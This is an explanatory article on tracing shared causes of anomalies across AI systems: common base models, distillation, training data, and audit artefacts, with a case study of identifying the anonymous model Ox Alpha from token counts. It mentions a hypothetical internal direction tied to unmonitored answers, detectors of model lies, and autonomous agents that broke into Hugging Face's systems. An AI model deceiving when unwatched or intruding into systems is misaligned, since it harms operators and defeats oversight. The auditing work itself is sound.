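# Detecting shared causes when separately audited AI systems show the same anomaly

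## One anomaly in many AI systems and its possible causes

Detecting shared causes in AI systems means trying to find out why models from different developers have the same unexpected trait. The trait may be a behaviour, such as a pet phrase, or a pattern visible only to someone with access to a model's internals. An upstream cause is anything earlier in the making of several systems that could give all of them the trait. Researchers looking for these causes draw on work about model provenance and on an older philosophical literature about what people can infer from a correlation. A model's provenance is the full record of where it came from (its weights, data, teachers and training recipe).

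In a hypothetical case, ten companies each deploy an AI assistant, and ten auditors, working separately, each examine one. All ten report the same internal direction, a pattern of activity inside the model that becomes strong when a user writes that nobody will check the answer. No developer put it there on purpose. The assistants are separately built only in the sense that different organisations made them, and they may still have features in common.

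The right response depends on the cause. If the ten assistants descend from one earlier model, its maker can fix the next version for everyone, and its unaudited descendants probably have the direction too. If the auditors all used the same faulty tool, the assistants need no repair. If any model trained on human writing ends up with this direction, customers can't avoid it by switching to another supplier.

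### How a language model is made, and where sharing enters

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece is. Few developers document how they build one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. It shows how much a developer takes from others even when it trains its models from scratch.

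The process starts with a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. The K2 team trained its own, but used a splitting rule in the style of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The next step is to choose the architecture, which is the layout of the layers the numbers pass through. For three of its models, the team adopted the depth, width and attention-head settings of three Qwen3 models. The developer then gives random starting values to the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in those layers. Models that start from different random values are independently initialised, even if everything after that is identical. Two developers will practically never draw the same starting values by accident, so an examiner who holds two sets of weights can apply exact tests of descent.

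In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens in batches, and after each batch an optimizer (a rule for adjusting the weights) changes the model to improve its predictions. The K2 team used AdamW, a standard optimizer, and initially aimed for the batch size of another company's model, DeepSeek-V3, when training the largest of the six. The training text came partly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from datasets published by the chip maker Nvidia. About 10 trillion tokens were synthetic, and much of that text came from Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Post-training then adds more examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the optimizer strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The team used two more teachers for this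 stage, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At deployment, a company adds instructions, tools and filters, which it may also copy from others.

Two small accidents in the same project show how models can pick up traits from their training data. When GPT-OSS wrote programming exercises for the K2 team, 73% of them ended by wishing the solver good luck, and the team removed the phrase before training. A second quirk stayed in the data. The team had recorded a Qwen model doing coding tasks, and in every recording the code was in a folder named /workspace. Models trained on the recordings kept looking for that folder even when it did not exist. When a task did not say where the code was, they used twice as many commands and their pass rate fell by 40%. If a second company had trained on these recordings, its model would probably have picked up the habit too. An auditor who blamed the Qwen model would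 have been wrong, because the habit came from how the recordings were set up.

Most developers skip the expensive early stages by adapting a base model, a trained model from which others are made by further training, pruning or merging. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Qwen's share of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, had reached 69% by February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama had fallen to 11%. Some derivatives are themselves adapted from other derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of model downloads go to systems at least two rounds of derivation from their origin. Companies don't always announce which base model they used. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users of the coding tool Cursor spotted references to Kimi in its new model, Composer 2, and the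 company then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reposted. Two of the ten assistants could therefore share an ancestor that their customers have never heard of, without anyone having acted improperly.

### Weights, activations and directions

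Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its weights for one particular input, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines them, and they change with every sentence. At a given layer the activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point **z** in a space of that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model keeps track of, such as its language or its tone, and a direction is a line in this space along which the feature's strength varies. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual measure of that strength, the projection

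α = ⟨**z**, **f**⟩ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

where **f** is a vector of length one pointing along the direction. In two dimensions, with **f** = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 4) has strength 5, and an activation of (4, −3), which is just as long, has strength 0.

"The same direction" is harder to define across two models, because independently initialised models number their internal dimensions arbitrarily and their layers may differ in width, so their vectors can't be compared directly. *SharedSAE* (2026) addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. One dictionary serves four language models, and each entry has its own direction in each model. The researchers pushed each model's activations along its direction for an entry and recorded which tokens became more probable. An entry for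 layered rock promoted "sedimentary" in Google's Gemma-3 and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. In a check of 90 entries, 88 matched the same concept in all four models. The method sometimes fails (entries for word fragments promoted incoherent tokens in every model), but the results show that models from different companies normally share many directions. In the hypothetical case of the ten assistants, the oddness of the direction therefore needs explaining more than the fact that all ten have it.

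### Six explanations

One possible explanation is that the direction is an artefact of the auditors' methods. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, a standard analysis still found components of the activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes that particular error but not others. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders often get about the same interpretability scores on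 random networks as on trained ones. If ten auditors work separately but run the same software on the same test prompts, their reports may all contain the same mistake.

If the direction is real, its cause may be a shared base model, distillation from a common teacher, shared training data, or a shared recipe, meaning the same architecture, optimizer or reward. The cause may also be convergent learning, in which independently initialised models arrive at the same solution because the task or the world favours it, rather than because of a shared ingredient. Each explanation implies predictions about systems outside the original ten.

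| Explanation | Which systems should show the anomaly | Which should not | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw shared by the audits | Anything put through the same audit, including networks with random weights | The same ten assistants, examined by an unrelated method | A changed tool, prompt set or correction; retraining the model makes no difference |
| Shared base model | The base model and most of its descendants, audited or not | Models with other ancestors, even after identical post-training | The same post-training applied to a different base |
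| Distillation from a common teacher | Students of that teacher, more strongly the more of its output they saw | Models finished before the teacher existed | Training text from another teacher or from people |
| Shared training data | Models trained on the documents in question, whatever their architecture | Models whose developers left those documents out | Retraining without the documents |
| Shared recipe | Models with the same component, even on different data | Models with the same data and another component | Retraining with that component exchanged |
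| Convergent learning | Nearly all models that do the task well, whatever their origin | Untrained models, and models for which the feature is of no use | No exchange of base, teacher, documents or recipe; only a change in the task itself |

The predictions overlap more than a table suggests. Every descendant of a base model inherits the effects of its training data and recipe, and published text from a teacher model is training data like any other. *K2-Horizon*'s corpus contains all of these. Several explanations can also be partly true, for instance when a teacher model introduces a habit and a shared reward then strengthens it.

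### What a correlation reveals

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach supplied the classic statement of the problem in a book published in 1956. Suppose two events A and B occur together more often than chance allows, so that P(A and B) > P(A) P(B), and neither causes the other. Reichenbach's common cause principle holds that some earlier event C then causes both, and that once C is given, A and B are independent:

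P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)

The same equation must also hold when C is absent, and C must make both A and B more probable. In Reichenbach's terms, C "screens off" A from B, meaning that if you already know whether C occurred, learning whether A occurred tells you nothing more about B.

The encyclopedia entry *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after eating tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are therefore ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. This correlation across nights points to a common cause of this type. On a particular night when both are ill, however, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.88, so on roughly one such night in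 eight it was not.

For the assistants, let A be "the first assistant has the direction" and B "the second has it". All ten assistants have the direction, so there is no variation among them and hence no correlation to explain. The auditors need systems without the direction before they can apply the principle, but such systems usually go unreported.

Possible common causes come in bundles. Companies that start from the same base model also receive its tokenizer, architecture and pretraining data, including any text from a teacher model in that data, so each of these candidates divides the systems into the same two groups. If two common causes operate at once, holding one fixed leaves the correlation produced by the other, and a true cause fails the screening-off test. The common cause principle also assumes that neither event causes the other, but the second assistant may have been trained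 on the first one's output. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one accompany high values of the other without a common cause. Similarly, any trait that becomes more common in AI systems each year will seem to link whichever recent models an auditor picks.

Changing one factor and retraining separates possible causes that usually occur together. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own original instruction data and each other's, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that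 shared a pretrained model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, and the seed had little effect. A survey of finished models could not have established this, because each pretrained model originally had its own instruction data.

The swap traces the cause to the pretrained model but not to a particular part of it, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text. To save computation, the researchers also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small adjustable matrices. This could exaggerate the pretrained model's influence. However, versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully retrained on two common instruction sets showed the same pattern, which removes much of this concern.

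Repeating a whole pretraining run with one factor changed costs far more, and few outsiders can afford it. The K2 team has published two models that come close to providing such a comparison. They have different architectures, with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters, but saw identical batches of text at every step. A trait found in only one of them can hardly come from the text alone, though it might come from the difference in size.

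### Telling a match from a coincidence

Most evidence about shared causes takes the form of a similarity score, which is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. Suppose investigators have a measure that runs from 0 to 1. To get a null baseline, they first apply it to 20 pairs of models known to lack the relation in question. One pair scores 0.6, another 0.5, and the other eighteen below 0.4. Three pairs known to be related score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The investigators then compare two of the ten assistants, and the pair scores 0.6.

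The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the two assistants are unrelated. One of the 20 baseline pairs reached 0.6, so the p-value is 0.05. A more careful convention also counts the tested pair, which gives 2 in 21, or about 0.10. If the investigators call every pair at 0.6 or above related, their false-positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs wrongly called related, is 5%, and they miss one of the three related pairs. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that a random related pair scores above a random unrelated one. The related pair scores higher in 58 of the 60 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

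The test is less reliable than these figures suggest. Ten assistants make 45 pairs, so a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about two false matches even if none of the assistants were related. The simplest correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by 45, but investigators would need a baseline of about 900 unrelated pairs to get below that level. The share of matches that are false also depends on how common related pairs are. If one pair in ten is related and the test catches two-thirds of those, then among 1,000 pairs it flags 67 correctly and 45 wrongly, so about two in five flagged pairs are unrelated.

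Choosing the baseline is harder than doing the arithmetic. *Dead Salmons* recommends networks with the same architecture and random weights. These will expose a flaw in the audit, but they cannot rule out convergent learning, because a random network has learned nothing. Ruling that out requires a baseline of trained models with no common ancestor, and such models already resemble each other a good deal, even in the wrong answers they give. Trained models that also have no data in common may be nearly impossible to find while everyone starts from the same public web.

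### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Grey-box access lies between the two, but its definition varies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines it as access to a deployed system's logs, hidden instructions and tool records, without the weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a finer scale that runs from the model's text to the probabilities behind it and then inward, layer by layer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes training data, code and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun count them as white-box. The difference matters here because the ten auditors must have had white-box access to find a direction, but this may or may not have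 included those materials. With weights alone, they could test for a common base model if they were allowed to compare two companies' weights. A developer's records show far more directly than the weights do which documents, teacher and reward went into its model.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much detectors improve with greater access to a model. In one experiment they trained small detectors to recognise lies by four open language models. Without access to the internal layers, a detector given 3,000 transcripts reached an average AUC of 0.90. With access to the layer nearest the output, a detector reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000; deeper layers added almost nothing. In another experiment, detectors had to notice when a developer had secretly reported a small classifier's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the final verdicts did no better than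 guessing (0.50), however much data it had. Even with full access and the most data, the lie detectors fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. If an auditor looks for the direction in an eleventh assistant and does not find it, the reason may therefore be a limitation of the detector rather than the absence of the direction.

Policy proposals would tie access to risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three levels of access and matches them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They range from black-box queries for minor updates to white-box access with comprehensive information. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. Goyal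 and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. To trace a common cause among ten companies, investigators would have to negotiate ten such arrangements. Without any such arrangement, they could still ask all ten assistants the same questions and compare the answers.

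## Wrong answers shared by separately built models

When investigators put the same questions to several models, they learn more from the wrong answers than from the right ones, because accurate models will agree on right answers anyway. A multiple-choice question has several wrong options, so if two models choose the same wrong one, something has probably pushed both towards it.

### How often models make the same mistake

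In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' errors match on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. In the third dataset, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, using 1,800 résumé-job combinations. The researchers scored 450 of these by hand and treated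 the difference between a model's score and their own as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to agreement with the others held constant. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6, while a large difference in size reduced agreement. Many models there are adapted from others and normally keep their architecture, so the 7.6 points probably include some effect of shared origin.

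More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. Two average Helm models from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, and a shared company adds only 2 points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer or architecture does. Better models may be converging, and independently trained models do develop similar internal representations. Another possible explanation is that accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong option may be nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

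A few pairs agreed far more often than the 60% average. Two Llama models, one of which also processes images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed, as expected of closely related models. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%. Both missed about 22% of the questions, roughly 3,100, and their answers differed on only about four of those. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. The usual level of agreement between models can't explain a match this close, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was shared weights, distillation or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

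### Allowing for tempting answers

Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people who write tests try to make the wrong options plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An investigator would learn very little about two of these models from finding that they made the same mistake.

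Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They gave ten benchmarks to 38 models, which make 703 pairs, and collected five answers per question from each model. Their score starts from all pairings of answers in which at least one model is wrong, and takes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The rate expected by chance is

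E = h × pq / (p + q − pq)

where p and q are the two models' error rates, and h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn from the other 36 models, coincide. The corrected score is κ = (observed − E) / (1 − E), which is 0 when the pair agrees no more than chance predicts.

Suppose two models are wrong 40% and 50% of the time, and they share a wrong answer in 30% of the relevant pairings. If the other models' wrong answers coincide half the time (h = 1/2), E is 0.14 and κ is 0.18. An investigator who assumed three equally likely wrong options would use h = 1/3 and get κ = 0.23, overstating the excess by about a quarter.

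The correction can hide an upstream cause that all the models share. Models may favor a wrong option because they all trained on the same false statement. The other 36 models would then choose it too, h would rise, and the correction would remove the effect under investigation. A high κ therefore points to something that a pair shares beyond what the whole population shares, but a low κ does not rule out a cause that affected every model.

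Tieman and Markou also asked whether models that write differently share fewer mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured distance with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

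Two answers that compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately and 900 together have a distance of 0.67. If they had more patterns in common and compressed to 650 together, the distance would be 0.25. Part of this distance reflects which characters a model uses most. The researchers therefore scrambled the bytes of every answer and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions predicted, leaving the part that depends on the order of the text.

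This remainder had a rank correlation of −0.216 with κ (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) when the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their answers were held constant, so pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval included zero on six. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the pairs closest in writing to 0.086 among the most distant, so even the most distant pairs shared more wrong answers on average than the correction allows for.

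The relationship is weak and depends on the adjustments. Without the scrambling step, its sign reverses (+0.101, with only accuracy held constant). With the scrambling step but no control for meaning, it is about −0.15 if accuracy enters as ranks and −0.03 if it enters as raw scores. The 703 pairs are also far from independent, since each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou say the evidence is observational, and a common teacher or base model could produce both the similar writing and the shared mistakes. The method needs only text, so an outsider could use it to choose which pairs to examine first.

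### Patterns that the audit creates

Some common patterns come from the test procedure. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Such a group naturally suggests that the questions depend on the same missing knowledge.

Ali first ran single models many times on the same questions. Because the weights are fixed, a gap in a model's knowledge lowers its success rate on a question in every run equally. It cannot make two questions succeed in the same runs and fail in the same others. Any such pattern must come from something the questions share within a run. To detect one, Ali computed the correlations between questions and took their largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the strongest common pattern. If the answers are independent, it should stay below roughly

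(1 + √(questions / runs))²

In 12 experiments in which every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the sampler's random draws), the largest eigenvalue always stayed within the limit. Ali then gave all the questions in a run the same seed. With 41 usable questions and 100 runs of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest eigenvalue was 10.00, above the limit of 2.69. Because every question received the same random numbers, a draw that favoured the letter B on one question favoured it on the others too. Putting shared worked examples before the questions had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters in the examples, and its largest eigenvalue reached 11.31, above the limit of 6.89.

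The next test compared 24 models on 500 questions. The strongest pattern was general skill, and the second looked like a shared gap in knowledge. To check, Ali moved the answer options to new letters. A knowledge gap should stay with the question, but this pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time, was largely responsible. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right under all four arrangements of the options, a marginal excess of shared errors remained. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. Common descent may explain that excess, but Ali did not test why those models fail together. The test would usually miss a pattern confined to nine questions, and it covered only small models.

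Ali studied which questions models get right, not which wrong option they choose, so these results do not overturn the agreement rates on the leaderboards, but they do show how much of a common pattern a test procedure can produce. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared how often models chose the same wrong option with the rate predicted from each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 graduate-level science questions they both missed, against a predicted 31%. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 10 of 14 against 38%, and with Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12 against 27%, a difference that could be chance. Letter preference therefore does not explain all the agreement, though the samples are tiny and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question,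 all four models chose D where the key had B, and a faulty key can make models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error.

There is also evidence that shared errors persist when the test procedure changes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. It stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or increased the randomness of sampling, and it rose to 0.456 when the models reasoned step by step first. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one particular prompt. However, all nine models received the same version each time, so a quirk of phrasing could still have affected them all at once. A stricter test would give each model a different wording.

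The ten auditors of the hypothetical assistants could apply the same idea by using different seeds, differently worded prompts and different grading methods. Grading by a language model needs particular care. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. An audit graded this way would miss a shared error rather than report one that doesn't exist.

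### From shared errors to shared web text

Two studies from 2026 trace shared errors to the public web text on which most models train. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, and says that separating them is beyond the study. Yet Spiro also suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data, because their biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release (correlation 0.87, p = 0.053). Five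 topics are very few for such a claim.

A correlation as high as 0.77 can arise even when models share no source and don't influence each other, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions of which half turn out yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, and the comparison would need people answering the same 568 questions.

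Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from four companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, compared with about five expected if their errors were independent and every item equally hard. But the items vary in difficulty, and a yes-or-no question allows only one wrong answer, so models that err together necessarily agree. Fukui also compared the models' biases, meaning how far their rates of false yeses and false noes on each question departed from guessing. The rank correlations between models were 0.85 to 0.98, but they are based on only ten questions. Across the 300 scripts, the correlations in accuracy were 0.37 to 0.58.

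Fukui concludes that the bias comes from the text all four models learned from, because they differ in nearly everything else. But the models also received identical prompts and were graded against the same answer key. One question, whether a script was "used for religion", accounts for 43.6% of the unanimous errors, and Fukui concedes that historians could reasonably dispute the key's answers to it. The agreement in bias remains without that question (average 0.87), so the disputed answers do not explain it. A shared teacher model might explain it, as might a tendency to say yes when a script's name sounds ancient.

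Shared web text is a plausible cause in both studies, but neither varied the text. To support this explanation, investigators would first have to vary the audit by wording the question differently for each model, adding versions in which the true answer changes from yes to no, and having a second set of experts check the answer key. They would also need to put the question to people who know nothing about the subject, because if those people make the same wrong guesses, the question itself may prompt the mistake.

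The decisive controls concern the training data. Investigators could compare models trained with and without the relevant documents. They could also search an open training corpus for the false claim and check whether models err more often where the claim is more common. If developers keep their data secret, statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a given text can partly help. Including models older than any likely teacher model would help rule out distillation.

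### How much ten audits count for

Correlation between systems also affects how much evidence ten matching reports provide. If n yes-or-no observations are independent and the probability of yes is p, their average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every two of them have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the covariances. The n observations are then worth as much as

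n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For ten assistants with r = 0.5, it is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. More assistants would barely help, since the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Kohli's nine judges come to 2.18 effective votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6. Asking one model repeatedly yields even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two independent ones.

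Correlation between models can make a match far less surprising. Suppose each model has a one-in-five chance of having a certain trait. If ten models were independent, all ten would have it about once in ten million cases. Now suppose that half the time all ten inherit the trait, or its absence, from one source, and are otherwise independent. Then r = 0.5, and all ten have the trait in about one case in ten.

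The value of 0.5 is illustrative. For the assistants, r would be the correlation, across many possible traits, between one assistant having a trait and another having it. An investigator cannot estimate r from the ten reports, because all of them are positive, or from the published agreement scores, because they measure other things and have different baselines.

| Source | What the score measures | Score | Value for comparison |
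|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Share of jointly missed questions with the same wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.33 for random choices |
| Tieman and Markou | Shared wrong answers beyond the rate predicted from other models | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0 |
| Kohli | Correlation between models in being wrong on an item | 0.39 | 0.06 after shuffling errors among items of similar difficulty |
| Spiro | Correlation between forecasts minus outcomes | 0.77 | Can reach 0.8 for independent guesses |
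| Fukui | Rank correlation between biases on ten questions | 0.85 to 0.98 | None given |

Kohli's score comes closest in form, but it concerns mistakes on test items, and a rare internal direction might be much more or much less correlated than those. Finding the trait in systems that have as little in common as possible with the original ten would be stronger evidence that it is widespread. Whether systems come from different companies is a poor guide to how much they have in common. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, hardly more than the 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

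## How the anonymous model Ox Alpha was identified

Company names are a poor guide to what systems have in common, so investigators need other evidence of what a system is made from. In August 2026 they had to find such evidence for Ox Alpha, a popular model whose maker was unknown, with only black-box access.

On 20 August a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page attributed it to a third-party provider that chose to remain anonymous. The model was free and accepted text, images and video. It soon topped the marketplace's usage chart with more than twice DeepSeek's traffic, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

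Developers suspected several companies of making Ox Alpha. *Ox Alpha is GLM* reports that vague posts by Google employees led many people to expect a new Gemini model. According to 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), others suspected Xiaomi because it had tested an earlier model on OpenRouter under the name Hunter Alpha. The leading suspect was Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. World Internet Conference (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5 had first appeared anonymously in February as Pony Alpha.

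On 24 August the research firm CTGT published a comparison of Ox Alpha with known models, which pointed to Zhipu. Two days later Zhipu told Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new GLM model. It then released the weights under the name GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The confirmation shows that the clues pointed to the right developer, but one correct identification isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate. Investigators would have to run the same tests on many models of known origin to estimate it.

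| Clue | Part of the system that produces it | How another company's model could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Text token counts | Tokenizer | Its developer copied the tokenizer or started from an open GLM model |
| Video token counts | Software that prepares video for the model | Its developer reused that software |
| Temperature ceiling | Host's request checks | Its host chose the same limit |
| Reasoning always on | Training or a host setting | Its developer or host made the same choice |
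| Error message | Host's server software | Zhipu hosted it |
| Pattern of refusals | Post-training, hidden instructions or a filter | Its developer had to meet the same legal rules |

### What token counts reveal

Services charge by the token, so they report how many tokens each request used, a number that depends on the tokenizer. Most tokenizers start from single bytes and learn from a sample of text which neighbouring pieces to join. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Thai has long Thai pieces and needs few tokens for a Thai sentence, while another may split the same sentence almost letter by letter. The count also depends on the tokenizer's splitting rules. For example, "2026" takes four tokens if each digit must be a separate token, and two if the rule allows groups of up to three digits.

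The count also includes text that the user never sees, such as the host's hidden instructions. If t(x) is the number of tokens in message x and c is this fixed overhead, the service reports

N(x) = t(x) + c

The difference between two messages' token counts, N(x) − N(y) = t(x) − t(y), does not depend on c. Suppose a Thai sentence and an English greeting use 115 and 78 tokens on the unknown model, and 40 and 3 on a candidate. Both differences are 37, so the tokenizers agree on this pair, and the unknown service adds 75 tokens to every request.

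Ben Davis, an independent researcher, sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 and found an overhead of exactly this size, with Ox Alpha's token count 75 higher every time (李, *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*). CTGT used eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated Chinese characters, and all eleven matched the GLM-5 vocabulary. Three days earlier, 凤凰网 had described an eleven-probe test by an unnamed user, which may be the same test. The test 凤凰网 described covered ten models, and none from a maker other than GLM's matched Ox Alpha on more than four probes. A probe made of digits took 29 tokens on both Ox Alpha and GLM, and 98 on DeepSeek.

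Separately built tokenizers would hardly ever match this well. If each probe had a 4-in-11 chance of matching and the probes were independent, all eleven would match about once in 68,000 attempts. The true chance is higher because the probes are not really independent. A tokenizer with few Korean pieces, for example, may also have few Thai ones. A larger problem is that the calculation ignores copying. Zhipu had already published the weights of earlier GLM models, and a company that adapted one would normally keep its tokenizer, so its model would also match on all eleven probes.

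A tokenizer match does not show that two models share weights, because a developer fixes the tokenizer before training and can use it for several independently initialised models. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), which used token counts on Zhipu's earlier anonymous model, warns that they identify a tokenizer family but cannot distinguish one GLM version from the next. Inferring the vendor from the tokenizer relies on providers usually having their own tokenizer and keeping it for years.

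Davis considered video the strongest evidence. Software selects frames from a video and converts them into tokens for the model, and developers do this in different ways. On four test videos, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, another Zhipu model. In both, the count did not depend on the frame rate, rose by about 147 tokens per second of video and changed with resolution in the same way. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Zhipu's own GLM-4.6V behaved differently, so the test could distinguish even between Zhipu models. However, it compared how the models' input was processed, not their weights.

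### Traces of the hosting service

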